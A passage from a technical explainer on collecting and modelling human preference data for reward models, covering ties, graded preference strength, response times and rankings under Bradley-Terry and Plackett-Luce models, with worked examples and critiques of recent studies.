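*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, from the same year, also had no human-labelled ties, which the paper lists as its main limitation. Two AI judges, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, marked pairs as equally good in a dataset of more than 160,000 human forced choices. The researchers then trained one model with ordinary DPO and another with a version that used the Rao-Kupper model for ties. The judge that had not labelled the ties compared the results.

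The tie-aware model's win rate rose with the share of tied pairs in the training data and was well above 50% when all the pairs were ties. This test favours the method, because the researchers raised the share of ties. The judges had marked only about 0.5% and 2% of the original dataset as tied, and the researchers expected so few ties to make little difference. The advantage was smaller with Qwen's ties than with Llama's, possibly because Qwen labelled too many pairs as ties.

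### Equal responses and equal models

Malik and colleagues test directly how reward models handle ties. Their benchmark has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the correct and incorrect answers should exceed the spread among the correct ones. The true rewards in the autumn-leaves example would pass, because the correct responses A, B and C lie within 0.6 of one another and the lowest of them is 1.4 above D.

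Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models with the standard Bradley-Terry loss on chosen and rejected responses, without modelling ties. Some still scored well on this part of the benchmark. A model based on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 88.3 out of 100, while one based on the 8B version and trained on the same data scored 76.4. Training Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on two preference datasets together gave a score of 87.6, compared with 62.4 and 56.0 for each dataset alone. Better data and a stronger starting model can partly compensate for not modelling ties, at least for short factual answers. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) both left out this part of the benchmark because it didn't suit their own evaluations.

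A tie between two responses does not show that the models behind them are equally good. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three datasets of Arena votes, in which 30% to 40% of votes were draws. Leaderboards usually respond to a draw by moving the two models' ratings closer together. When Tang and colleagues ignored draws in updating the ratings, their predictions of all votes, including draws, became 0.5% to 3% more accurate in relative terms, depending on the rating system. Leaving out the same number of votes at random had almost no effect, so the gain didn't come from using less data.

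They then had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the gap between the two models' ratings had little effect on the likelihood of a draw. Two models asked for the capital of France will probably both answer correctly, so their answers are almost no help in judging which model is better overall.

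This finding is a good reason to be careful with draws on leaderboards, but it doesn't count against using ties to train a reward model. Two correct answers to an easy question are about equally good, and the reward model should score them that way. The study also put all draws into one category, so it doesn't show how many came from users who thought both responses were bad.

### When annotators overuse the tie button

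A tie is the easiest answer to give without reading, so a developer should compare tie rates across annotators. The comparison is fair only if the annotators saw similar pairs, because an annotator who gets many easy prompts will have good reason to call more ties. The simplest solution is to assign pairs at random from a common pool.

Suppose two annotators each judge 200 such pairs, and one calls a tie on 20% and the other on 35%. The 15-point difference is 3.4 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 pairs each, it would be only 1.7 times the standard error, and the developer should wait for more data. AI judges need the same check. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Llama marked 847 ties and Qwen 3,553 in the same dataset, although both received the same question.

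A high tie rate alone doesn't show that an annotator is careless. Some people just need to see a larger difference before they choose, as the spread of tie rates in the aesthetics study suggested. Pairs with an obvious difference help to distinguish these annotators from careless ones. For example, one annotator might read everything but have a Rao-Kupper threshold of 1, while another has a threshold of 0.5 but calls a tie without reading on a quarter of the pairs. Their tie rates are similar on B against C, at 46% and 43%, but differ on A against D, at 22% and 33%. If the rewards differ by 5, the rates are 2% and 26%. The developer can mix in a few pairs where one response is plainly wrong or off topic, and look for annotators who still call ties. Plotting each annotator's tie rate over a working session also helps, since a rate that climbs towards the end suggests tiredness.

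When careful annotators have different standards for calling a tie, the developer can estimate a separate threshold for each person, or several thresholds per person if annotators also grade how much better a response is. Careless ties contain no information about the responses, so the developer should discard them and have someone else judge the pairs.

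## Asking how much better the preferred response is

A developer collects strength grades by adding a second question to a forced choice. Meta's Llama 2 project (2023) offered four answers: significantly better, better, slightly better and negligibly better. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets have three grades on each side, stored as one signed number from −3 to 3, with zero when neither response comes out ahead. Annotators in HelpSteer3 gave only non-zero grades, so a zero there presumably comes from combining several people's judgments. In HelpSteer2's training data, zeros make up 22% of 8,677 pairs, according to counts in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026).

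The annotator has to decide where "slightly" ends and whether the grade measures the size of the improvement or confidence in the choice. The two can differ. The spelling correction mentioned earlier is a certain but small improvement, while a reader without medical training may suspect that one of two answers is dangerous without being sure which. The instructions should specify which meaning applies, because some training methods treat a grade as a size and others treat it as a probability.

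### Four ways to train on a grade

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three existing methods and proposes a fourth. In the formulas below, d is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one, and k is the grade.

The Llama 2 developers put a margin inside the loss:

loss = −log σ(d − m(k)).

The margins tried were 3, 2, 1 and 0, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". The difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses must exceed the margin to get the low loss that a plain forced choice would give any positive difference.

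*HelpSteer2-Preference* put a weight outside the loss instead:

loss = −w(k) · log σ(d),

with weights of 3, 2 and 1. One "significantly better" then counts as much as three records of "slightly better".

Apple's developers (2024) turned the grade into a soft label, a probability that the chosen response really is the better one:

loss = −p(k) · log σ(d) − (1 − p(k)) · log σ(−d).

Typical values of p are 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. With p = 0.95, the loss is the same as if 95 of 100 annotators had chosen the preferred response and 5 had chosen the other.

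The fourth method is an ordered logit, a standard statistical model for ordered answers. It extends the Rao-Kupper tie model to several thresholds on each side, and the annotator reports the grade whose interval contains the perceived difference. Thresholds ζ₁, ζ₂ and ζ₃ mark where "slightly better", "better" and "significantly better" begin, so

P(grade k) = σ(d − ζ_k) − σ(d − ζ_(k+1)),

and the top grade, which has no upper limit, has probability σ(d − ζ₃). The loss is −log of the probability of the grade the annotator gave. Training adjusts the thresholds together with the rewards.

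Suppose an annotator calls A significantly better than D, and the reward model already puts A 2.0 above D. With illustrative thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3, the four losses are:

- margin: −log σ(2 − 3) = 1.31
- weight: −3 · log σ(2) = 0.38
- soft label: −0.95 · log σ(2) − 0.05 · log σ(−2) = 0.23
- ordered logit: −log σ(2 − 3) = 1.31

The sizes of these losses cannot be compared across methods. How strongly each record pushes the two rewards apart is more informative, especially when compared with a second record in which the annotator calls A slightly better than B and the model gives A a reward 0.5 higher than B's.

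| Method | Force on A over D, "significantly better" | Force on A over B, "slightly better" |
|---|---|---|
| Grade ignored | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Margin | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Weight | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Soft label | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Ordered logit | 0.73 | 0.23 |

Without grades, the comparison of A with B has a larger effect on training. The ordered logit reverses this, because a difference of 2.0 is still too small to make "significantly better" a likely answer.

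The margin loss and the ordered logit agree exactly on the first record because, for the top grade, the ordered logit is a margin loss whose margin is the learned threshold ζ₃. They differ on lower grades because the ordered logit also penalizes a score difference that is too large for "slightly better", and the margin loss does not.

### How far apart are the grades?

Margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 assume equal steps between strength grades. A margin also sets only a minimum difference between the two rewards, so a record of "slightly better" keeps pushing them apart however far apart they already are. A weight sets how much a record counts in training without specifying a distance between the rewards, and training still pushes them apart without limit.

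A soft label p sets a target for the difference d, the value at which σ(d) equals p. The four probabilities above correspond to differences of 0.62, 1.10, 1.73 and 2.94, so the step to the top grade is about two and a half times as large as the step from "negligibly" to "slightly". A developer who picks round probabilities may not notice that the steps are uneven. The ordered logit pulls the difference for each intermediate grade towards the middle of that grade's interval. With the thresholds used here, the middle is 1.0 for "slightly better" and 2.25 for "better". The model estimates the intervals from the data, so they need not be equal.

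To see how much these choices matter, suppose annotators follow the ordered logit with thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 and judge each pair a very large number of times. The next table gives the difference each method would learn from each pair on its own. The first three methods drop ties and use their values for the top three grades.

| Comparison | True difference | Margin | Weight | Soft label | Ordered logit |
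|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.5 | 1.62 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| B against C | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| A against D | 2.0 | 4.59 | 2.73 | 1.41 | 2.00 |

The ordered logit recovers the true differences only because the example assumes that annotators behave as that model describes. All the methods keep the order, but margins distort the proportions most. The true difference between A and D is four times the difference between A and B, but training with margins reduces that ratio to less than three.

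When the thresholds are learned, training can have no finite solution. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that this happens if every grade in the training data falls in its correct interval, because doubling all the rewards and thresholds then always lowers the loss further. They therefore add a penalty on the size of the thresholds, and the developer has to choose its weight. Useful weights in their experiments ranged from 0.1 to 5, depending on the model and dataset, so the method still requires manual tuning.

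### Does the ordered logit train better reward models?

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and on HelpSteer3, starting from Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B. They compared margins, weights and soft labels with three versions of their own method. The symmetric ordered logit uses the same thresholds for left and right, the asymmetric one learns them separately, and a third version sums a penalty for each threshold that the reward difference falls on the wrong side of. The symmetric version usually beat the asymmetric one. This makes sense if software randomises the order of the responses, because separate thresholds could then capture little except position bias.

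The benchmarks were RewardBench and RM-Bench, which measure how often a reward model gives the better of two prepared responses a higher score. Each method has 12 overall scores, one for each combination of two datasets, three starting models and two benchmarks. The last two columns of the table show results from a different test, in which the model had to predict the annotators' grade for 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2.

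| Method | RewardBench, Llama trained on HelpSteer2 | Mean of the 12 scores | Times first | Exact grade | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric ordered logit | 0.843 | 0.711 | 7 | 29.7% | 72.5% |
| Margin | 0.802 | 0.691 | 1 | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Weight | 0.757 | 0.694 | 2 | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Soft label | 0.722 | 0.668 | 1 | 12.9% | 47.8% |

The remaining first place went to the version that adds up threshold penalties. The paper claims consistently competitive or superior performance. The symmetric ordered logit is the best single choice on these figures, but its lead is not consistent. It won two of its seven first places by 0.003 or less, and it tied for last on RewardBench with Zephyr and HelpSteer2. The study used one random seed throughout, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

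The main comparison has no model trained on the same pairs without grades, so it can't show how much the grades help. A separate analysis, for Llama and HelpSteer2, includes one, a plain Bradley-Terry model. It ranked 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly, compared with 282 for the symmetric ordered logit. The paper emphasizes the size of the errors more than their number. When the plain model was wrong, it scored the worse response higher by an average of 3.83, compared with 0.50 for the ordered logit. But the penalty on the thresholds also keeps the ordered logit's rewards small, so part of this reduction may come from the smaller scale. The paper doesn't report the errors relative to each model's typical reward difference.

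Predicting the exact grade is hard. A model that always predicted zero would be right on about 22% of pairs if the held-out pairs resemble the training pairs, so 29.7% is a modest score. Predictions for HelpSteer3 were better, with about 55% exactly right and 85% within one grade. The other three methods don't predict grades, so the researchers fitted thresholds to their finished reward models, using the same data that had trained those models. Since a model's reward differences tend to be larger on pairs it has already seen, thresholds fitted on fresh pairs might have narrowed the gap.

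### When annotators grade differently

Afsharrad and colleagues also corrupted the training grades to test how robust the symmetric ordered logit is to labeling errors. In one test they moved labels one step up or down the −3 to 3 scale with equal probability, and in the other they replaced labels with random ones.

| Share of labels corrupted | RewardBench, one-step shifts | RewardBench, random labels |
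|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

The one-step shifts are random, so they cancel out on average, although the paper calls them systematic and compares them to an annotator who always overstates or understates preferences. It credits the learned thresholds with absorbing this bias. The shifts also can't reverse a preference, because one step down from "slightly better" is a tie. They are therefore unlikely to lower scores much on a benchmark that checks only which response scores higher. The score at 100% is 0.038 above the score at 75%, although the labels are worse, which suggests that runs can differ by this much. The ordered logit's average leads over the other methods are between 0.018 and 0.043.

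Under a truly uniform shift, every annotator might exaggerate by one grade, reporting "better" for a slight preference and "significantly better" for anything stronger. Training would lower the thresholds to match and could leave the rewards unchanged, but the data would no longer distinguish the top two grades.

If only half the annotators exaggerate, no single set of thresholds fits everyone. For a true difference of 2.0 and the thresholds used earlier, an ordinary annotator reports "significantly better" 27% of the time and an exaggerating one 62% of the time. This mostly adds noise if developers assign prompts to annotators at random, but if the exaggerating annotators judge most of the medical prompts, the reward model will learn that differences between medical answers are larger than they are. Neither the study's shifts nor a uniform shift tests this case, because the effect depends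 on which annotators graded which prompts.

### Margins that depend on the prompt

The ordered logit also extends to DPO, by using the reward difference that DPO implies, but Afsharrad and colleagues left this untested. Khorasani and colleagues start instead from DPO with fixed margins of 3, 2 and 1, and add a scale q for each prompt, because annotators may be less certain about some prompts than others. They try two formulas, where d is the implied reward difference:

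score = d/q − m(k), or score = (d − m(k))/q.

Both formulas use the loss −log σ(score). If A is significantly better than D, the margin is 3. When q is 2, the first formula gives a positive score only if the difference exceeds 6, so an uncertain prompt requires a larger difference. The second formula still requires only a difference above 3, but the record has a weaker effect on training. At a difference of 2.0, the gradient with respect to the difference has a magnitude of 0.31, compared with 0.73 when q is 1.

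Most prompts have only one pair, which is too little data to estimate a scale for each prompt, so the researchers divide the prompts into five groups and train five preliminary models, each on four of the groups. They record how far each model's reward differences fall short of the margins on the group it hasn't seen. They then train a small network to predict q, between 0.5 and 2, from the content of the prompt. Prompts on which the preliminary models fall short tend to get a larger q. The shortfall may mean that annotators were uncertain or that the preliminary models were poor at those prompts, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish the two.

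The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HelpSteer3 and used a separate reward model to compare its responses with those of an ordinary DPO model on 800 prompts. The strongest method also divides each response's log ratio by the number of tokens (the short pieces of text a language model processes) so that length alone doesn't make the differences larger.

| Training method | Uses grades | Win rate against DPO |
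|---|---|---|
| Fixed margins | Yes | 54.8% |
| Margins and prompt scale | Yes | 55.8% |
| Margins and length adjustment | Yes | 56.6% |
| Margins, length adjustment and prompt scale | Yes | 65.3% |
| SimPO, a variant of DPO with its own length adjustment | No | 58.9% |

The prompt scale clearly helps when the length adjustment is in place. The full method won 57.7% of direct comparisons with the version without the scale. On AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the full method's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 21.6%, compared with 17.8% without the scale and 16.4% for DPO.

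The case for the grades themselves is weaker. Fixed margins gained less than five points over DPO, and almost nothing with a smaller 1B model (50.6%). SimPO, which doesn't use the grades, still did better than margins with the length adjustment alone. Each result also comes from a single training run, and the five preliminary models add a good deal of computation that DPO didn't use.

The same paper checks more directly whether grades contain information. For each pair in part of HelpSteer3, the researchers held out one annotator and kept only cases where the others all preferred the same response. When the others' average grade was between 1 and 1.5, the held-out annotator agreed with their choice 96.4% of the time. When the average was above 1.5, all 3,929 held-out votes agreed. Stronger grades therefore predict more reliable choices in this dataset, but perfect agreement is suspicious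 in human data. If the dataset's developers removed pairs with widely differing grades before release, that alone could have produced this pattern.

### Sliders

A slider replaces the named grades with a continuous scale between the two responses. The annotator drags a handle towards the better response, moving it further if the preference is stronger. Wilde and colleagues proposed this for teaching robots in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021).

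The simplest way to train on a slider is to treat the position as a soft label, with 0.5 in the middle. But small movements near the ends then have a large effect on the target difference. Moving the handle from 0.50 to 0.55 changes the target difference by 0.20, while moving it from 0.90 to 0.95 changes it by 0.75, and at the very end of the line the target difference is infinite. Few people can place a handle that precisely. A developer can cap the label, or divide the line into a few intervals and use an ordered logit, although the intervals lose most of the extra precision that justified the slider.

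### Inferring strength from agreement or response time

Developers can also look for signs of preference strength in data they already have. *ResponseRank* (published in December 2025) can use response time or the agreement among several annotators on a pair.

The method assumes only that, among similar comparisons by one annotator, faster choices reflect larger differences in reward. It doesn't convert seconds into rewards. It sorts the comparisons by time and trains the reward model to reproduce that order, using the Plackett-Luce model to rank comparisons rather than responses. A fixed entry with a difference of zero comes last, which trains the model to score every chosen response above the one it beat.

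For example, suppose an annotator chose A over D in 20 seconds and A over B in 45. With the true rewards, the model gives this order a probability of

e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5 + e^0) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^0) = 0.74 × 0.62 = 0.46.

If the annotator had made the same choices but taken longer over D, the probability would be only 0.14. A list with a single comparison gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so a developer can mix in records without timing data.

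On simulated choices and response times, the method matched Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% as much data. The paper also tested it on MultiPref, a dataset of real preferences from 227 crowdworkers with four annotations per pair, and averaged the results over 30 runs. Using agreement as the signal raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry and matched Bradley-Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. That reduction is only worthwhile if the developer already wants several annotations per pair. The experiment didn't compare this approach with collecting one annotation on each of four different pairs, which a developer could do with the same budget.

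Strength grades were a weaker signal. MultiPref annotators marked each preference as slight or clear, and ranking comparisons by these marks gained only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The paper suggests that the marks are noisy and that, with only two grades and one much more common than the other, few pairs of comparisons have the different marks needed to rank them. This result is weak evidence against finer scales.

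Response time performed poorly on MultiPref, even though the method only compared times from the same annotator on texts of similar length. This is probably because the interface also required annotators to grade the preference, judge separate qualities and justify their answers, so the recorded time covered much more than the choice. Response time also depends on how fast a person reads, how long the responses are and how difficult the subject is. In the simulations, ignoring differences in speed between annotators removed most of the method's advantage.

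If an annotator clicks through some pairs without reading them, those pairs get the shortest response times, and a method that treats faster choices as stronger preferences ranks them as the strongest. A developer who uses response times should record the time taken to choose separately from the time spent on any later questions, and discard answers that are too fast for anyone to have read both responses.

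## Ranking several responses at once

An annotator can also rank several responses to one prompt from best to worst. OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, did this to collect comparisons faster. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that annotators saw four to nine responses to each prompt, scored each from 1 to 7, and then sorted them into ranks.

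A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. For example, the ranking A, B, C, D contains six pairs: A over B, C and D; B over C and D; and C over D. A ranking of nine responses contains 36. These are implied pairs, because the developer reads them off the ranking instead of asking about each one directly. They fit the Bradley-Terry loss and DPO unchanged, but the 36 pairs from one ranking aren't necessarily equivalent to 36 separate forced choices.

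### Why six implied pairs are not six judgements

Four responses have 24 possible orders, so a ranking of them holds at most log₂(24) ≈ 4.6 bits of information. Separate forced choices on the six pairs have 2⁶, or 64, possible outcomes and hold at most 6 bits. For nine responses, the limits are 18.5 bits for a ranking and 36 bits for separate choices.

The 40 sets of pairwise results that a ranking can't represent all contain cycles, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, the ranking also puts A above C, even if the annotator never compared those two. In a ranking of four responses, the three pairs of neighbours therefore determine the results for all six pairs.

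Rankings may therefore make annotators look more consistent than they are. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected about 94,000 pairwise judgements on answers to questions about videos. They merged these into 57,998 preferences, then dropped 22% of them to remove cycles. Many of the cycles came from disagreement between annotators. If the annotators had ranked the answers instead, no single annotator's record could have contained a cycle, and the developer would have lost one of the signs of vague criteria described earlier.

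One mistake can also affect several of the pairs implied by a ranking. If an annotator ranking four responses misses an error in response A, they will probably place A above the other three, which affects three pairs. Misunderstanding the prompt or preferring long answers affects all six.

### The Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, a response's chance of being picked is proportional to e raised to its reward. For the autumn-leaves example, this gives

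P(A, B, C, D) = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.5 + e^1.4 + e^0) × e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + e^1.4 + e^0) × e^1.4 / (e^1.4 + e^0)

= 0.437 × 0.470 × 0.802 = 0.165.

With only two responses, there is one step and the formula becomes Bradley-Terry. To train a reward model on whole rankings, the developer uses the negative log of the ranking's probability as the loss. The same loss works for DPO because the formula depends only on differences between rewards.

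*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) gives an equivalent description in which the annotator perceives each response's reward plus a random error and sorts by the result. The annotator makes one error per response, not one per pair, so pairs that share a response are correlated. A beats C in 65% of all rankings, but in 75% of the rankings where A beats B. Pairs that share no response, such as A against B and C against D, are independent in this model, although a misunderstood prompt could still link them.

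Multiplying the six Bradley-Terry chances as if they were independent gives a different answer:

0.62 × 0.65 × 0.88 × 0.52 × 0.82 × 0.80 = 0.122.

The result is lower than 0.165 because this calculation gives 44% of the probability to cycles, which cannot occur in a ranking. If we exclude the cycles and rescale so that the probabilities of the 24 possible orders add up to 1, the probability of A, B, C, D becomes 0.216, which is too high. Treating the pairs as independent therefore makes the most likely order look more certain than it is.

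Plackett-Luce assumes that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other responses are on the screen, and near-copies violate this assumption. Suppose C is almost a copy of B. Most annotators who prefer A to B will also prefer A to C, so A should still rank first about 62% of the time, but the model predicts 46%. Several responses sampled from one language model can easily include near-copies, so the developer should remove these before asking for a ranking.

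### Why shuffled pairs made InstructGPT's reward model overfit

InstructGPT's developers first split the rankings into pairs and shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. A single pass through this dataset made the reward model overfit, meaning that it learned details of the training responses that didn't help on new ones. The reward model was prone to overfit if it saw the data more than once, and shuffling had a similar effect because each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model could train on it eight separate times in one pass.

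The remedy was to process all the pairs from one prompt together and average their losses:

loss = −[1 / (K(K − 1)/2)] × the sum of log σ(r(higher) − r(lower)) over all the pairs.

Here "higher" and "lower" refer to the responses' places in the ranking. The reward model scores each of the K responses once, computes all the pairwise differences from those scores, and makes one update. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, this greatly improved accuracy on held-out data and saved computation. Each training batch contained 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs.

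Lambert points out that averaging also stops prompts with many responses from dominating the loss. If the developer added up the pairs instead, a ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four. Averaging makes the two count equally, which gives the longer ranking a little too little weight, because it contains more information. If the responses are nearly equal in quality and annotators follow Plackett-Luce, the best weight for the ranking of nine is three times that of the ranking of four. A developer who always ranks the same number of responses can ignore this.

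### How much evidence a ranking provides

Survey statisticians use the design effect to correct for answers that come in groups. If each group has m answers and any two answers in a group have correlation ρ, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

and dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers they are worth. With six implied pairs and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.5, so the six pairs are worth about 2.4 independent ones. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine are worth only 3.1, and with this correlation no ranking can be worth more than 3.3, however long it is.

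This formula applies to averages, such as the share of pairs on which a reward model agrees with the annotators. Suppose the share is 70% across 500 prompts with four responses each. Treating the 3,000 implied pairs as independent gives a 95% margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, but if pairs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the correct margin is 2.6 points. The developer should collect more prompts rather than longer rankings to measure agreement more precisely.

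Longer rankings are more useful for learning the rewards themselves. When responses are nearly equal and annotators follow Plackett-Luce, a ranking of four responses provides as much information about rewards as 3.8 separate forced choices, and a ranking of nine provides as much as 12.3. These figures are optimistic because they leave out shared misunderstandings, but they show that long rankings can still be useful for training when the design-effect figure is low.

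The correlation calls for some care in testing as well:

- Keep all the pairs from one prompt on the same side of the split between training and test data. If the developer assigns 10% of pairs to the test set at random, there is an 81% chance that "A over B" and "B over C" are both in the training set when "A over C" is in the test set, so the training data already imply the answer. InstructGPT's developers went further and split by user, so that nobody's prompts appeared on both sides.
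- Give each prompt a fixed weight in the reported accuracy, so that a few long rankings don't determine the result.
- Calculate margins of error from whole prompts. One way is to draw prompts at random with replacement many times, keeping each prompt's pairs together, and see how much the result varies. If only a few annotators did most of the work, draw annotators instead.

### Which pairs can a developer keep?

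Splitting a complete ranking into all its pairs is consistent under Plackett-Luce, meaning that the estimate approaches the truth as the amount of data grows, even though the pairs are not independent. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett--Luce model* (2023) explains that each implied pair, taken alone, follows Bradley-Terry. Splitting loses only the dependence between pairs from the same ranking.

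Neighbouring pairs imply all the others, but keeping only them to reduce the correlation gives wrong rewards unless all the items are equally good, as Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues prove in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*. The developer then counts A against D only when the annotator has placed them side by side, which usually means that A looked worse than it is or D looked better. In the autumn-leaves example, the odds of A beating D are 7.4 to 1 over all rankings but only 3.4 to 1 when the two are neighbours. Using only neighbouring pairs therefore gives an estimated reward difference of 1.24, when the true difference is 2.0.

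The paper tested this on simulated rankings of ten items. Using all the pairs was about as accurate as fitting the Plackett-Luce model directly and ran much faster. Using only neighbouring pairs was clearly less accurate. With real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, using only neighbouring pairs again did worst, although the researchers believe Plackett-Luce fits those data poorly.

Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, work out which pairs a developer may keep. Under Plackett-Luce, a developer who keeps a rank's pair with any lower rank must keep its pairs with all lower ranks. For example, with four responses, the developer may keep the best response's three pairs and drop the other three. The rule depends on the assumption about annotators' errors. If annotators pick out the worst response first and work upwards, a developer who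 keeps a rank's pair with any higher rank must keep its pairs with all higher ranks. If errors follow the normal distribution, the developer must keep every pair.

| Pairs kept from a ranking of four | Plackett-Luce, best first | Plackett-Luce in reverse, worst first | Normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Best against each of the others | Consistent | Biased | Biased |
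| Worst against each of the others | Biased | Consistent | Biased |
| Neighbours only | Biased | Biased | Biased |

If the errors are normal, the developer must also replace the logistic function in the pair formula with the normal cumulative distribution function. Nobody knows which of these assumptions fits a given team of annotators, so keeping all the pairs is safest.

### Splitting the ranking or using it whole

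Both approaches are consistent, but splitting rankings into pairs loses some accuracy. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that when the dataset is large, rewards learned from whole rankings vary less around the true values than rewards learned from the split pairs. Whole rankings also did better in their simulations, which used 10 to 500 rankings of four or nine responses, and the advantage was larger with nine.

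Splitting rankings into pairs is only slightly less efficient for rankings of the usual length. When the responses are nearly equal in quality, a developer who splits them needs about 6% more rankings of four responses, or about 14% more rankings of nine, to reach the same accuracy. The proof also assumes that annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model and that training adjusts only the reward model's final layer. In practice, annotators may not rank this way, and training usually adjusts every layer. InstructGPT's method therefore seems a reasonable default, and a developer has more reason to try the whole-ranking loss when the rankings are long.

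### Asking only for the best and the worst

In best-worst choice, the annotator names the best response and the worst one and leaves the others unordered. If A is best and D is worst among four, this settles every pair except B against C, which is often the pair the annotator would have found hardest. Four responses allow 12 answers, so each answer gives at most 3.6 bits, one bit less than a full ranking. Best-worst choice settles a smaller share of the pairs in a longer list. With nine responses, it settles 15 of 36, compared with five of six for four responses.

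Best-worst choice produces a partial ordering, so the usual practice of weighting every available pair equally no longer gives consistent estimates. Khetan and Oh explain which pairs are safe to use under the Plackett-Luce model. The developer looks for any response that splits all the others into those known to be better and those known to be worse, with at least one in the worse group, and keeps only the pairs between that response and the worse group. In a best-worst answer over four responses, only the best response qualifies, which leaves three pairs. Asking for the best response alone would give the same three pairs, so the question about the worst is unnecessary.

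Following this rule strictly isn't worthwhile with four responses. If a developer uses all five settled pairs in the autumn-leaves example, the frequencies for each pair overstate the differences by 5% to 10%. For example, the difference between A and D comes out at 2.17 instead of 2.0. The developer can also avoid the bias altogether by adding the Plackett-Luce probabilities of the two complete orders that fit the answer:

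P(A best, D worst) = P(A, B, C, D) + P(A, C, B, D) = 0.165 + 0.152 = 0.316 (the terms are rounded).

With nine responses, 5,040 orders fit each answer, and this sum takes a lot of computation during training. Khetan and Oh developed their rule for problems of this size. They also show that accuracy depends on the weight given to each safe group of pairs, and that equal weights can be much less accurate than the best weights.

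### Are the lower ranks reliable?

Annotators may take less care over the bottom of a ranking because they are tired by then, the instructions tend to emphasize the best response, and two bad responses can be bad in ways that are hard to compare. Long lists make this worse. Zhu and colleagues restrict their analysis to short lists because people have trouble comparing many items at once, and cite a recommendation to use no more than seven.

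Suppose an annotator picks the best and second-best responses as Plackett-Luce describes, then tosses a coin for the last two places. The frequency of "C over D" drops from 80% to 69%, and training on all the pairs would give a difference of 0.81 between C and D instead of 1.4. The difference between A and B hardly changes (0.48 instead of 0.5) because those two rarely end up at the bottom together. Careless ranking of the last places therefore mainly makes bad responses look less bad. In this example, response D gives a false explanation, so the error affects the comparison a developer would most want to get right.

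Under Plackett-Luce, the same rewards should explain every step of the ranking. To test this, a developer can fit one reward model to the choices of the best response and another to the order of the last two. If the second model gives much smaller reward differences for similar pairs of responses, the lower ranks are noisier. The developer can then drop the pair formed by the last two places and keep the other five. These five pairs satisfy the rule for Plackett-Luce, and in the coin-toss example they restore the correct difference of 1.4 between C and D.

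In simulations by Azari Soufiani and colleagues, with 100 rankings of ten items, estimates became more accurate as the researchers used more of each ranking. The simulated annotators were equally careful at every rank, so the result doesn't show how much of a real ranking to keep.

### Ties within a ranking

InstructGPT's interface encouraged annotators to give two responses the same rank if they were similar in quality, and the developers dropped the tied pairs before training. If an annotator ties B and C, the remaining five pairs are the same five that best-worst choice would settle, but the statistical problem is different. Khetan and Oh assume that the developer decides in advance which parts of the order to ask for, whereas here the annotator leaves out a pair because the responses seem close. Their rule therefore can't be used to tell which pairs are safe. The Davidson-Luce model of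 Firth and colleagues, mentioned earlier, handles ties in choices among several items.

When three or more responses share a rank, a tie between any two of them is weaker evidence that they are equal than a tie from comparing that pair alone. Suppose an annotator doesn't notice differences below 0.5, and A is 0.4 better than B, which is 0.4 better than C. In separate comparisons, the annotator would tie A with B and B with C, but would choose A over C. The annotator can't record this in a ranking with shared ranks, and must either tie all three or separate two responses that seem equal.

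### What implied pairs cost and save

Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, used a simulation to compare asking for pairs with asking for rankings. They gave each of 1,000 imaginary texts a true score for how biased its language was, added errors to the judgements, and measured how well each method recovered the true order. For the same number of pairs, those implied by rankings gave worse results than those asked for directly.

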